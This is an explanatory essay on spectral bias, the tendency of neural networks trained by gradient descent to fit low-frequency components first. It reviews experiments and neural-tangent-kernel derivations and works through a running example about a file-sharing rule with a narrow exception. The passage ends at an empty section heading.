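# Spectral bias, the frequency principle and the objectives neural networks can learn

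## Background: target functions, frequencies and training

Spectral bias, or the frequency principle, is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slowly varying part of a target before the rapidly varying part. For example, a network trained on a curve with a broad swell and a fine ripple fits the swell early and the ripple late, and sometimes training ends before it has fit the ripple. The effect matters most when a small change in the input should produce a large change in the output.

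Suppose an office program handles requests for documents under the rule "share the file unless the recipient left the company yesterday". Two requests can have the same sender, file, wording and recipient's job title, differ only in one date, and need opposite answers. A network trained on examples of such requests might learn the rule, or it might learn something smoother, such as sharing with everybody. Which one it learns matters to people concerned with the risks of advanced AI, because some dangerous behaviour would also depend on telling nearly identical situations apart, and spectral bias might keep training from producing it. The same bias might also make a network learn good values less precisely, since they are full of exceptions of this sort.

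### A network as an adjustable function

A function assigns an output to every input. A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, and changing them changes which output goes with which input. One of the smallest useful networks takes a single number x and returns

h(x) = a₁·tanh(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·tanh(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₘ·tanh(wₘx + bₘ),

a form that Xu, Zhang and Cai (2025), in *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods*, use for a simple analysis of the bias. Here tanh is a fixed S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and each of the m terms, or neurons, contributes one copy of it. The parameter w sets how steep the copy is, b shifts it sideways, and a sets its height and sign. Larger networks stack layers of neurons, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and many of them replace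 tanh with ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Nor does the input have to be a single number. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values, and a network that classifies it is a function of 784 variables.

The target function is the input-output rule from which the training data come. Training works only from examples of it: inputs x₁, x₂, … paired with the right outputs y₁, y₂, …. The loss measures how far the network's outputs miss. A common choice is half the sum of the squared errors,

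L(θ) = ½ Σ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)²,

where θ stands for all the parameters together. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step a computer works out, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew a little (the collection of these slopes is the gradient), and then moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction.

For example, take the function f(x) = wx, with one parameter, and a single example, x = 1 and y = 2. If w starts at 0, the output is 0, the loss is 2 and the slope is −2. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to 0.2, and the error falls from 2 to 1.8. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, so the next two steps bring it to 1.62 and then about 1.46. In a real network, many components of the error shrink at once, possibly at different rates.

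### Many functions fit the same data

A network is trained to a low loss on examples so that it will generalise, that is, produce correct outputs on inputs that were not in the training data. The examples alone cannot guarantee this, because infinitely many functions pass through any finite set of points and differ elsewhere. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it favour some of these functions over others.

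Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates the idea with a high-order polynomial, f(x) = w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …. Wilson adds to the loss a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for each coefficient, with γ greater than 1, so that a coefficient on a high power of x is penalised more than an equal coefficient on a low one. If the data lie on a straight line, many settings of the coefficients fit them perfectly, but the straight line has the smallest penalty, so the model learns that. If the data bend, the model uses higher powers as needed. On three problems of differing complexity, and at every training set size, a 15th-order polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both an unpenalised one and a plain quadratic. Wilson calls the penalty a soft inductive bias because it rules nothing out, unlike a hard restriction such as allowing only quadratics. The difference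 matters for the file rule because enough evidence can overcome a soft bias.

Neural networks have a simplicity bias even without a penalty like the one Wilson used to give the polynomial its bias. Part of this bias exists before training. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes earlier work which found that the map from parameters to functions is biased toward functions of low complexity.

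The amount of evidence needed to overcome such a bias depends on how much the more complex function improves predictions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as the search for the shortest description of the data. The total length is the number of bits needed to write down the model, plus the bits added for each example it predicts imperfectly. As an invented example, suppose that "always share" takes 100 bits to write down and adds 0.5 bits per example, while the rule with its exception takes 1,000 bits and adds 0.1 bits per example. "Always share" then gives the shorter total up to 2,250 examples, and the rule with its exception does so beyond that. If the exception is rarer, "always share" adds fewer bits per example, so it takes more examples before the longer rule gives the shorter total.

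Marty and colleagues tested the account on handwritten digits with added misleading colours and marks, and the networks moved from one kind of solution to another as the account predicts. The bias could hurt by favouring an easy but unreliable cue, such as colour, over the digit's shape, but it could also keep networks from relying on intricate cues that would fail in a new setting.

Simplicity can be measured in more than one way. The function sin(50x) is simple by description length, because it takes only a few characters to write, but not by frequency, because it oscillates rapidly. Spectral bias is the form of simplicity bias that concerns frequency, so a finding about short descriptions does not necessarily apply to it.

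### Splitting a function into waves

One example of a target function is f(x) = sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), with x running from −π to π. Over this interval, the three waves complete one, three and five cycles respectively, and these counts are their frequencies. Their sum is a single uneven curve in which the separate waves are no longer visible.

Fourier analysis recovers them, and it does so for far more than sums that somebody assembled from waves in the first place. As Morin (2009), in *Fourier analysis*, explains, any reasonably well-behaved function that repeats with period L equals a constant plus a sum of waves,

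f(x) = a₀ + Σ [aₙ cos(2πnx/L) + bₙ sin(2πnx/L)],

with n running over 1, 2, 3 and so on. The coefficients aₙ and bₙ give the amount of each wave in the function. To find one of them, multiply the function by the wave in question and take the area under the product over one period. The product of two different waves has as much area below the axis as above it, so every wave drops out except the matching one. For the target above, multiplying by sin(3x) gives three products. Those that involve sin(x) and sin(5x) integrate to zero, the square of sin(3x) integrates to π, and dividing by π gives a coefficient of 1, as it should.

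The same calculation works on the output of a partly trained network. Xu, Zhang and Cai use it on a network learning this target to measure how much of each wave the network has reproduced at each stage of training.

When a function has many inputs, "frequency" can mean two things, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Frequency Principle*. Image frequency describes how brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a single picture. Brightness is constant across a blank wall but changes abruptly at a sharp edge. Function frequency describes how the output changes as the input changes. For a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, it measures how quickly the output changes as a given pixel gets brighter or darker. If the function has strong high-frequency components, a slight change to the picture can change the classification. Spectral bias concerns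 function frequency, which is what "high-frequency" refers to from here on.

A function can be smooth in one region and change abruptly in another. In *Spectral Bias in Practice*, Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021) blended one photograph gradually into another and recorded a classifier's output along the way. In more accurate classifiers, the output varied more slowly between two pictures of the same class and faster between pictures of different classes, which suggests that a good classifier has its high frequencies at the class boundaries.

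### Thresholds and narrow exceptions

The smoother a function is, the less high frequency it contains. A lecture on Fourier series from MIT OpenCourseWare ranks some standard shapes by how fast their coefficients shrink as the frequency k increases. The coefficients of a cubic spline, a curve of smoothly joined cubic pieces, fall as 1/k⁴, so a few waves give nearly the whole curve. They fall as 1/k² for a ramp with a corner and as 1/k for a sudden jump. For an infinitely narrow spike, they do not fall at all.

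The square wave, which sits at 1 for half its period and at −1 for the other half, has the series

(4/π) · [sin(x) + sin(3x)/3 + sin(5x)/5 + …].

Its first three terms are the three waves of the earlier target, with the faster two scaled down. Stop there and the jump becomes a slope. Morin plots a similar case, a sawtooth that climbs steadily and then drops at once, rebuilt from 1, 3, 10 and 50 waves. The drop steepens each time, and at 50 the likeness is very good apart from some wiggles and an overshoot beside the drop. (The overshoot never goes away. As more waves come in it gets narrower, but its height stays near 9% of the jump.)

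We can treat the file rule the same way by plotting the right answer against the recipient's leaving date, with 0 for "share" and 1 for "refuse", and taking one year as the repeating period. If we read the rule broadly enough to cover everyone who has already left, its graph is a step. A sum of waves that stops at ten cycles a year takes about five weeks to change from one level to the other. This may do little harm if the program rounds the output to the nearer answer, because then only the point where the curve crosses one half matters, and a gentle slope can cross in the right place.

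Read literally, the rule applies only to people who left yesterday, so its graph is a spike one day wide. With ten waves, the output on that day reaches only about 0.06 instead of the correct value of 1, so it rounds to 0 and the exception is lost. Roughly 95 waves are needed for the output to exceed one half. A narrow exception is therefore harder to fit than a sharp threshold, although both need high frequencies for an exact fit.

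### What a network can represent and what training finds

Neural networks can represent such functions. Two ReLU neurons are enough to produce a near-jump. The function ReLU(x)/ε − ReLU(x − ε)/ε equals zero up to x = 0 and one from x = ε onward, and ε > 0 can be arbitrarily small. Two more neurons bring the output back down to zero, turning the jump into a spike.

The review by Xu, Zhang and Cai recounts the main general theorems on what networks can approximate, beginning with George Cybenko's proof that a wide enough network with one hidden layer of S-shaped neurons can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Later work showed that nearly any nonlinear curve except a polynomial can replace the S-shape.

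These theorems show that suitable parameters exist but give no method for finding them. Gradient descent starts from one setting of the parameters, usually random and with fairly small values, and follows the slope of the loss from there rather than searching all possible settings. The near-jump above has parameters of size 1/ε, which is far from such a start when the jump is very sharp. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) point out that networks expressive enough to fit even random pairings of inputs and outputs perfectly still fit the low frequencies first.

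Training may therefore fail to produce the file rule even if the network could represent it. Training that is slow to fit a fine distinction may still fit it eventually, depending on how long training lasts and how much the remaining error counts in the loss.

So far, every example has come with its correct answer. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, and training adjusts it according to the results. The reward is a number that scores what happened. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions from what it observes. The value function gives the total future reward expected from a state. A network can represent any of these three functions, and each has slow and fast components. The file rule is part of a policy, and a reward that drops sharply only when a file goes to someone who left the day before has the same one-day spike.

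## What experiments on spectral bias found

Spectral bias is a claim about the order in which training removes error. The residual, r(x) = f(x, θ) − y(x), is the network's output minus the target at any point in training, and Fourier analysis splits it into waves of different frequencies. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the low-frequency waves shrink toward zero much faster than the high-frequency ones, and in many cases a noticeable high-frequency residual remains even after the loss has practically stopped falling.

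To compare waves of different sizes, researchers usually track the relative error at each frequency k,

Δ(k) = |ĥ(k) − f̂(k)| / |f̂(k)|,

where f̂(k) is the amount of the wave in the target and ĥ(k) is the amount in the network's output. It equals 1 when the network has none of the wave and 0 when it has reproduced the wave exactly. The loss alone can hide a missing wave. If a target consists of a slow wave of height 1 and a fast one of height 0.1, a network that has fitted only the slow one has already removed 99% of the squared error, although its relative error on the fast wave is still 1.

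### The discovery in 2018

Rahaman and colleagues posted their paper in June 2018 and called the effect spectral bias. On 3 July, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) described the same order of learning in *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain* and called it the Frequency Principle. Each paper mentions the other as simultaneous work. Both groups wanted to know why networks with enough parameters to fit pure noise often generalise well.

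Other researchers had already suspected that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones. But they had worked with real datasets, where simplicity is hard to quantify, according to Xu, Zhang and Luo's review of the field, *Overview Frequency Principle/Spectral Bias in Deep Learning* (2024). Both groups began with curves that have a single input, which are easy to plot and to split into waves.

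### Ten waves and one network

In their main experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a network to fit a sum of ten sine waves on the interval from 0 to 1. The waves had frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles, and each was shifted sideways by a random amount. The network had six layers of 256 ReLU neurons and was trained on 200 evenly spaced points on the curve. Four points per cycle of the fastest wave are enough to determine it, so a shortage of data cannot explain any delay in fitting it.

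Training ran for 80,000 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. Every step used all 200 points, because training on random subsets would have added noise. Every 100 steps, the researchers measured how much of each wave the output contained, and they averaged the results over ten runs with different shifts.

With all ten waves at the same height, the network fitted them in order from the slowest to the fastest. To test whether networks simply fit the largest parts of a target first, a second version used heights that rose steadily from 0.1 for the slowest wave to 1 for the fastest. The fastest wave then contributed a hundred times as much to the squared error as the slowest, but the network still fitted the slow waves first. Making fine detail matter far more to the loss did not make the network fit it first, at least in this setting.

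In a further test, Rahaman and colleagues trained the network on a similar sum of equal waves, with frequencies from 10 to 50, then shifted all its parameters at once in a random direction and measured how much of each wave survived. They repeated this for 100 directions and shifts of various sizes. The high-frequency waves were much more fragile than the low-frequency ones. The researchers take this to mean that a network can express high frequencies only when its parameters are finely tuned to work together, so the settings that do this make up only a small part of all possible settings.

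The first experiments by Xu and colleagues used targets with jumps. One was the function sin(x) + 2 sin(3x) + 3 sin(5x), rounded to the nearest multiple of 2 so that its graph was a staircase. The network captured the main peaks in the target's frequency spectrum in order from low frequency to high, even though the higher-frequency waves among the three main ones were larger.

Researchers also showed that learning low frequencies first can help. They took a rounded sine wave, added random noise to 300 training points, and tracked the error on separate test points. The test error fell at first and later rose again. At the turning point, the network had captured the main slow wave and little else, and from then on it was mostly fitting noise. Spectral bias may therefore explain why stopping early, a standard remedy for overfitting, works when the noise lies mainly at high frequencies. Stopping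 early would also discard real fine detail along with the noise.

The order of learning also depended on the initial weights. In these experiments the network began with small random weights, so its initial output was nearly flat. When Xu and colleagues made the initial weights about a hundred times larger, the output fluctuated strongly from the start, and the network no longer clearly learned low frequencies before high ones. Both versions fitted the training points, but the one with large initial weights still fluctuated between them and did badly on test points.

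### Measuring the order on real images

A Fourier transform over MNIST images would need 2⁷⁸⁴ points even with only two points for each of the 784 pixels, so researchers have to measure something less than the full transform.

One solution, which Xu and colleagues used in their 2019 paper, is to measure frequency along the single direction in which the training pictures differ most from one another (the first principal component). They reduced each picture to its position along that direction, which let them treat both the correct label and the network's output as functions of one variable and compare them frequency by frequency. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the networks captured the low frequencies first and the higher ones gradually.

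The previous test covered only one of 784 directions, so the same paper adds a cruder test that covers all of them at once. For each picture, the researchers averaged the labels of all the training pictures, giving more weight to those whose pixels were closer to its own. They treated this average as the low-frequency part of the label and the remainder as the high-frequency part. They split the network's outputs in the same way and compared the errors of the two parts during training. The low-frequency error fell faster for every width of averaging they report, both in small networks and in VGG16, a deep image classifier of the kind then in practical use. The test doesn't distinguish individual frequencies, but it shows that the order in which the network learns low and high frequencies is not specific to the one direction tested earlier.

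Rahaman and colleagues tested MNIST indirectly, by adding a wave to the correct labels as noise and recording how well the network predicted the clean labels of other pictures. Low-frequency noise did lasting damage to these predictions, but high-frequency noise hardly affected the best score because the network learned the true labels before it began to fit the noise. Xu and colleagues objected that this method contaminates the labels. The objection is fair, though the two approaches gave consistent results.

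Both image datasets had most of their content at low function frequencies, which suits a learner with this bias. For contrast, Xu and colleagues tried the parity function, which multiplies ten inputs that are each 1 or −1, so changing any one input flips the output's sign. They trained a network on 200 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The network fitted those 200, but its output over the full set was wrong at almost every frequency.

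Their explanation is aliasing, in which a fast wave sampled too sparsely looks like a slow one. With nine evenly spaced samples, for example, a wave of ten cycles passes through the same points as a wave of one cycle. The 200 examples of parity contained false slow waves of this kind, and the network used them to fit the data. More training on the same examples would not have corrected this, since the network already fitted them.

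### Function frequency and image frequency

All of these measurements concern function frequency, not image frequency. The two are easy to confuse, but one can be high while the other is low. Suppose a network scores how well a picture matches a fixed pattern of fine stripes by multiplying each pixel by the corresponding value in the pattern and adding up the results. The stripes have a high image frequency, but the score is a linear function of the pixels, so its function frequency is low. Now suppose another network switches between "yes" and "no" every time the whole picture gets 1% brighter. Its function frequency is very high, even though it ignores all the detail in the picture.

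One well-known demonstration makes it easy to confuse the frequencies in an image with those of the function a network learns, because in this case they are the same. The review by Xu and colleagues shows a network that takes the coordinates of a point in a photograph and returns the brightness there, so the function it has to learn is the photograph itself. As expected, the network produces a blurred version first and fills in the details later. A classifier instead takes the whole picture as input, and spectral bias does not imply that it must learn to detect blurred shapes before fine textures.

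### Where image classifiers vary quickly

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues measured function frequency in larger and more modern classifiers. They first adapted the noise method to CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took some probability away from the correct class and spread it evenly over all ten classes, varying the amount as a wave across the space of pictures. They then checked on separate pictures whether the network's predictions followed the wave.

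The networks learned slow enough waves almost immediately but failed to learn fast enough ones in 250 passes through the training data. Wider networks learned a given frequency more readily, so the limit varied between models. The check used separate pictures, so a network that memorised the altered training labels without learning the wave would also have failed it. The failures may therefore reflect the difficulty of inferring a fast wave from 50,000 pictures as much as slow fitting.

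Their other method gradually blends one photograph into another. It works on trained models and doesn't change the labels. Along each path of 50 to 100 blended pictures, they calculated what share of the variation in the output lay above a set frequency. On CIFAR-10, they compared this share between paths that cross classes and paths that stay within one class. The difference was larger in the more accurate of the six models. It also grew when they trained a model for longer, gave it more pictures, or used better data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures). Overall, the better models learned functions with more high-frequency content, but these functions varied less around examples from any one class.

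The results on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, were similar but less consistent. The gap between the two kinds of path again grew during training, but the frequency within classes fell for some designs and rose for others, though more slowly than between classes. The output of ResNet50, a standard model, also varied faster within classes whose members look very different from one another, which makes sense if a diverse class needs a more complicated function.

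These results are correlations, and classifiers are not normally given half-and-half blends of two photographs. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training makes a network smooth everywhere. They are some evidence that networks can learn sharp thresholds, but weaker evidence that they can learn narrow exceptions, such as the single day in the file rule, because a boundary between two large classes has plenty of examples on both sides.

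### Distinctive textures and late edges

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) studied image frequency and got a result that seems at first to contradict spectral bias. They divided the range of image frequencies into four bands and generated four sets of artificial pictures, each with four classes. One class in each set contained waves from a single band, with a different band in each set. The other classes mixed several bands and were harder to tell apart. A ResNet18 network learned the single-band class first in all four sets, even when that band was the highest and the pictures contained only the finest detail.

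In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, photographs of zebras have unusually strong middle and high image frequencies, while photographs of hummingbirds are unusually weak at almost all frequencies. Classifiers distinguished both classes early in training. What a classifier learned first depended on which feature best separated the classes, whether coarse or fine.

This result is consistent with the earlier experiments. The strength of the finest detail in a picture changes gradually as the pixels change, so a low-frequency function can use it to pick out zebras. But the result does rule out the popular reading of spectral bias, that networks always learn the broad outline of a picture before its fine detail. A difference that looks subtle to a person may be large and simple for the network.

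A network can also learn an easy feature instead of the intended one. Wang and colleagues filtered images of container ships to keep only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most to a trained network for recognising them, and the network still recognised the ships. When they filtered pictures of other things in the same way, the network tended to label those as container ships too. It apparently relied on particular frequencies that happened to occur with ships in its training data.

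The order of learning depends on more than frequency. Each wave in a picture has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. An edge appears where many waves line up, so edges depend on the phases. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, trained a small network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace. They tested it on ordinary patches and on patches with the phases swapped between the two classes. Early in training the network did about equally well on both, so it must have been using amplitudes alone. Later its performance on the swapped patches got worse, which shows that it had begun to use the phases.

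Ricci and colleagues prove that a single artificial neuron needs roughly N³ examples to learn a difference carried only by the phases, where N is the number of pixels. Doubling the number of pixels multiplies the requirement by about eight. The proof applies to synthetic data in which all waves have equal average strength. Natural pictures are easier, because their slow waves are much stronger than their fast ones. The network could tell the two textures apart only by phase, and it learned to do so much sooner when the researchers gave both the same natural mix of amplitudes than when they set all amplitudes equal. The pattern also appeared in ResNet18 on ImageNet photographs.

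The paper distinguishes this effect from spectral bias because networks learn amplitude before phase whatever the frequency of the wave. A network may therefore learn a distinction late for reasons unrelated to how abruptly the target function changes, so a delay alone is not evidence of spectral bias.

### How general the order is

In their 2025 review, Xu and colleagues treat the low-to-high order as well established for networks with common settings. It appears in shallow and deep networks, with tanh and ReLU, with different loss functions, and whether each training step uses all the data or a random batch. They note that it also appears when plain gradient descent is replaced by quasi-Newton methods, which use an estimate of the loss's curvature to choose each step.

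The Jacobi method, a classical technique for solving large systems of equations by repeated correction, removes high-frequency error first, so spectral bias is not a general feature of such methods. In their 2019 paper, Xu and colleagues compared it with a neural network on Poisson's equation, which in its simplest form asks for a curve with a given curvature at each point. The network found the low-frequency parts of the solution first, while the Jacobi method found the high-frequency parts first. The quickest approach was to train the network for a while and then refine its answer with the Jacobi method.

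Neural networks can also fail to learn low frequencies before high ones. Xu and colleagues' review gives several ways to cause this, including starting with large weights and replacing tanh or ReLU with a very narrow bump-shaped curve, which consists mostly of high frequencies. When they used such a curve, the network learned no frequency clearly ahead of the others. It fitted its training points but oscillated wildly between them, which suggests that the usual bias is part of the reason ordinary networks generalise.

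High frequencies converge much faster if the loss function penalises errors in the slope of the output as well as in its value. The slope of sin(kx) is k·cos(kx), so an error in a wave of frequency k counts k² times as much in the squared slope as in the squared value. Such losses are common in physics problems, where the equations contain slopes, and there the usual order, low frequencies before high, may disappear or even reverse.

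According to the same review, researchers have not yet established how fast each frequency converges in a network of ordinary size trained on arbitrary data. They have precise rates only for extremely wide networks, whose behaviour during training is simple enough to calculate.

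## Why smooth components are fitted first

In a very wide network, each parameter moves so little during training that the error obeys a linear equation. Solving the equation gives a learning time for each frequency. The derivation assumes a squared loss and plain gradient descent.

### How a training step on one input changes the others

Gradient descent on the loss ½ Σ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)² moves each parameter θₚ at the rate

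dθₚ/dt = −Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · ∂f(xᵢ)/∂θₚ,

where r(xᵢ) is the residual at training input xᵢ and t is training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). When the parameters move, the output changes at every input x, including inputs outside the training data. Adding up the effects of all the parameters gives

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ) · r(xᵢ), with K(x, x′) = Σₚ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ.

K is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how far a training step on one input changes the output on another.

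For the one-parameter function f(x) = wx, the slope with respect to w is x, so K(x, x′) = x·x′. At the single example x = 1 the kernel equals 1, so a step of size 0.1 removes a tenth of the error, as in the earlier calculation. The same step changes the output at x = 2 by twice as much.

In that case the kernel does not depend on w, but in most networks it depends on the parameters, so it changes during training. For example, f(x) = a·w·x has the kernel (a² + w²)·x·x′. If a and w both start at 1 and training raises the output at x = 1 from 1 to 4, both parameters end at 2, and K(1, 1) grows from 2 to 8. The kernel changes much less in a network that adds up 10,000 such neurons and divides the sum by 100. If half of the products a·w start at 1 and half at −1, the output starts at 0. To raise the output at x = 1 to 3, training has to change each product by only about 0.03, and K(1, 1) grows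 from 2 to 2.0009.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced the kernel in 2018. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) explains that the kernel tends to a fixed function as the width goes to infinity, provided the random initial parameters have the right scale. Researchers call training under these conditions the lazy regime.

### Splitting the error into parts

With a fixed kernel, write the residuals at the n training inputs as a list r and the kernel values between those inputs as a table H. The equation becomes dr/dt = −H·r. Some patterns of error, called eigenvectors, have the property that H only rescales them: H·v = λ·v. The number λ is the eigenvalue. Every possible error is a sum of such patterns, and the amount of pattern i in it shrinks independently of the rest:

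cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) · exp(−λᵢ·t).

Suppose two training inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other. The eigenvalue is 1.9 when both outputs have the same error and 0.1 when their errors are equal and opposite. A step that raises one output raises the other nearly as much, so when one output must rise and the other must fall, the two corrections almost cancel. The network therefore removes the common error 19 times faster than the difference between the errors.

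The file rule has the same structure, except that ordinary requests greatly outnumber exceptions. Suppose nine requests have the answer 0 ("share") and one has the answer 1 ("refuse"), again with a kernel value of 0.9 between any two. The common error now has an eigenvalue of 9.1, and every difference still has an eigenvalue of 0.1. Starting from an output of 0, the network removes about 99% of the common error in half a time unit, when its outputs on all ten requests are between 0.09 and 0.15. Its output on the exception passes 0.5 only at about 5.9 time units, or about 59 if the kernel value between requests is 0.99. So the delay depends on how similar the inputs are under the network's kernel, which may differ from how similar they look to a person.

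Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, proved a version of this result for two-layer networks of large but finite width, with no assumption about the labels. They also showed that components with small eigenvalues require more examples, wider networks and more time to learn. A network too narrow to fit all its data can still learn the components with large eigenvalues.

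### Why the patterns are waves

So far, nothing in the derivation mentions frequency. Frequency comes in through the shape of the kernel, which Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out for inputs spread evenly around a circle. They considered an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network in which gradient descent adjusts only the first layer. Its kernel depends only on the angle α between two inputs:

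K(α) = (1/4π) · (cos α + 1) · (π − α).

This equals 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/8 for inputs at a right angle and 0 for opposite ones.

Applying this kernel to a function replaces the function's value at each point with a weighted sum of the values around it, using the same weights everywhere on the circle. This changes a wave's height but not its frequency, so waves are the eigenvectors (or eigenfunctions, when the inputs fill the whole circle). A slow wave has similar values around any point, which add up in the sum, while the crests and troughs of a fast wave mostly cancel, so its eigenvalue is small.

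Basri and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues exactly. For odd frequencies k from 3 upward, they are 1/(π²k²). For even frequencies they are larger, about 2.2 times this value at k = 2 and 1.21 times at k = 4, but the ratio approaches 1 as k grows. The eigenvalues therefore fall as 1/k² at high frequencies.

If the neurons lack the shift parameter b, the eigenvalues of the odd frequencies from 3 upward are zero, so the network can learn a wave of frequency 4 but not one of frequency 3. In the experiments, such a network made no significant progress on the odd frequencies. The low-to-high order therefore depends on the kernel, and changing the network's design can break it.

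### How long each frequency takes

Reducing a component to a fraction δ of its initial size takes time t = ln(1/δ)/λ, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. If λ is 1/k², leaving out the constant, reducing the component to 1% of its initial size takes about 4.6k² time units.

| Frequency k | Eigenvalue | Time to reach 1% error | Error left at t = 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 18 | 32% |
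| 5 | 0.04 | 115 | 83% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 460 | 95.5% |
| 50 | 0.0004 | 11,500 | 99.8% |

The equation is linear, so the height of the wave does not appear in the formula. A wave ten times as tall takes just as long to fit to within 1% of its height. This explains why Rahaman and colleagues still saw the slow waves fitted first when they made the fast ones taller.

A larger step size does not solve the problem either. Each step multiplies a component by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size, so the component grows if η exceeds 2/λ. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits the step size for all components. The step size in the table cannot exceed 2, so the wave with k = 50 needs at least about 5,750 steps.

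Basri and colleagues tested the prediction by training networks on single waves until 5% of the error remained. Training time grew as k to the power 1.93 for a two-layer network, 1.94 for a network with five hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 2.11 for one with ten hidden layers and connections that skip layers. The last two are far from infinitely wide, and gradient descent trained all their layers, so the k² law holds for simple targets well beyond the assumptions used to derive it.

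In another run, the target was the sum of two waves with frequencies 4 and 14. The network had fitted the lower-frequency wave after 50 passes through the data, but it took about 22,000 passes to fit the whole function. Under the k² law, the higher-frequency wave should take only about 12 times as long to fit as the other, so this run shows which wave is fitted first but is a poor guide to how quickly each is fitted.

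For the file rule, suppose leaving dates are spread evenly around the year, the eigenvalues are 1/k², and the right answer is 1 on one day and 0 on all others. The output on that day then passes one half after about 4,300 time units, more than 900 times as long as the slowest wave takes to reach 1% error. A threshold halfway through the year is learned much sooner. Every wave in the series for a square wave crosses zero at the jump, so the output changes sign in the right place as soon as the slowest wave appears.

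The eigenvalues also affect which function the network ends up with. As Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, explain, many functions may fit the data, and in the lazy regime gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest value of

Σₖ |f̂(k)|² / λₖ,

where f̂(k) is the amount of wave k in the function. If the eigenvalues are 1/k², this sum is proportional to the average squared slope. It works like Wilson's penalty on high powers, except that nobody has added it to the loss. Basri and colleagues give an example in which a network learned from 32 points on a circle with a stretch of data missing. It filled the gap with a slow wave, although a more direct curve would also have fitted the points.

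### More dimensions and uneven data

On a sphere, functions called spherical harmonics take the place of waves, and their degree k takes the place of frequency. According to *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density* (Basri, Galun and colleagues, 2020), when inputs with d coordinates are spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenvalues fall as 1/k^d and the learning time grows as k^d. A circle has d = 2, which gives the k² law. An ordinary sphere has d = 3, and the exponents measured for it in the 2019 paper were between 2.74 and 3.13. With ten coordinates, doubling the frequency multiplies the learning time by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

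According to Cao and colleagues, this rule holds when k is much larger than d, the number of dimensions, so in ten dimensions it does not cover a step from k = 2 to k = 4. When d is much larger than k, their lower bound on the eigenvalue shrinks by a factor of roughly d for each additional degree. For inputs with 784 coordinates, like the MNIST pictures, the bound for degree 4 is about 600,000 times smaller than the one for degree 2. Real pictures are not spread evenly over a sphere, so this figure does not predict how long a digit classifier takes to train.

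The number of independent harmonics grows about as quickly. Cao and colleagues point out that a network trained on n examples can reasonably be expected to learn fewer than n independent components. When the input has many dimensions, the amount of data may therefore limit what a network learns before training time does.

Uneven training data also change the order in which a network fits components. Basri and colleagues (2020) divided a circle into regions, each with a constant density of training inputs. They proved that a two-layer network in the lazy regime learns a wave of frequency k in time of order k²/p, up to logarithmic factors, where p is the lowest density. In a test with densities in the ratio 1:2:4, the network converged 1.96 and 3.89 times as fast in the two denser regions as in the sparsest.

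Basri and colleagues conjecture that, in higher dimensions, the time needed to learn a component of frequency k grows as k^d/p, where d is the input dimension and p is the local density of the training data. When one half of an ordinary sphere had two, three or four times the density of the other, the denser half converged 1.76, 2.45 and 2.99 times as fast. They attribute the shortfall from the predicted ratios of 2, 3 and 4 to the sampling of the inputs.

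A network can therefore take as long to learn a low-frequency wave where data are scarce as a high-frequency wave where data are dense. For example, a wave of frequency 10 takes no longer to learn than a wave of frequency 1 if the data around it are a hundred times denser. In one experiment, the network took 40 passes through the data to fit the low-frequency part of the target in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency part in the dense region. Even with early stopping, a network may therefore fit noise where examples are plentiful before it learns the signal where they are few. A rule with a rare exception is slow to learn in full because the exception is narrow, which requires high frequencies, and has few examples near it.

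Within a region where the training data are evenly spread, networks still learn low frequencies first. Cao and colleagues found the same order on three kinds of uneven data, and *Tuning Frequency Bias in Neural Network Training with Nonuniform Data* (2022) proves that the bias remains on such data.

Depth makes only a modest difference. In the 2020 calculations, the eigenvalues of deep and shallow networks fell at the same rate at high frequencies. At low frequencies, those of deep networks fell more slowly, so deep networks, unlike shallow ones, should learn frequencies 6 to 10 almost as fast as 1 to 5.

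### The smoothness of the neurons

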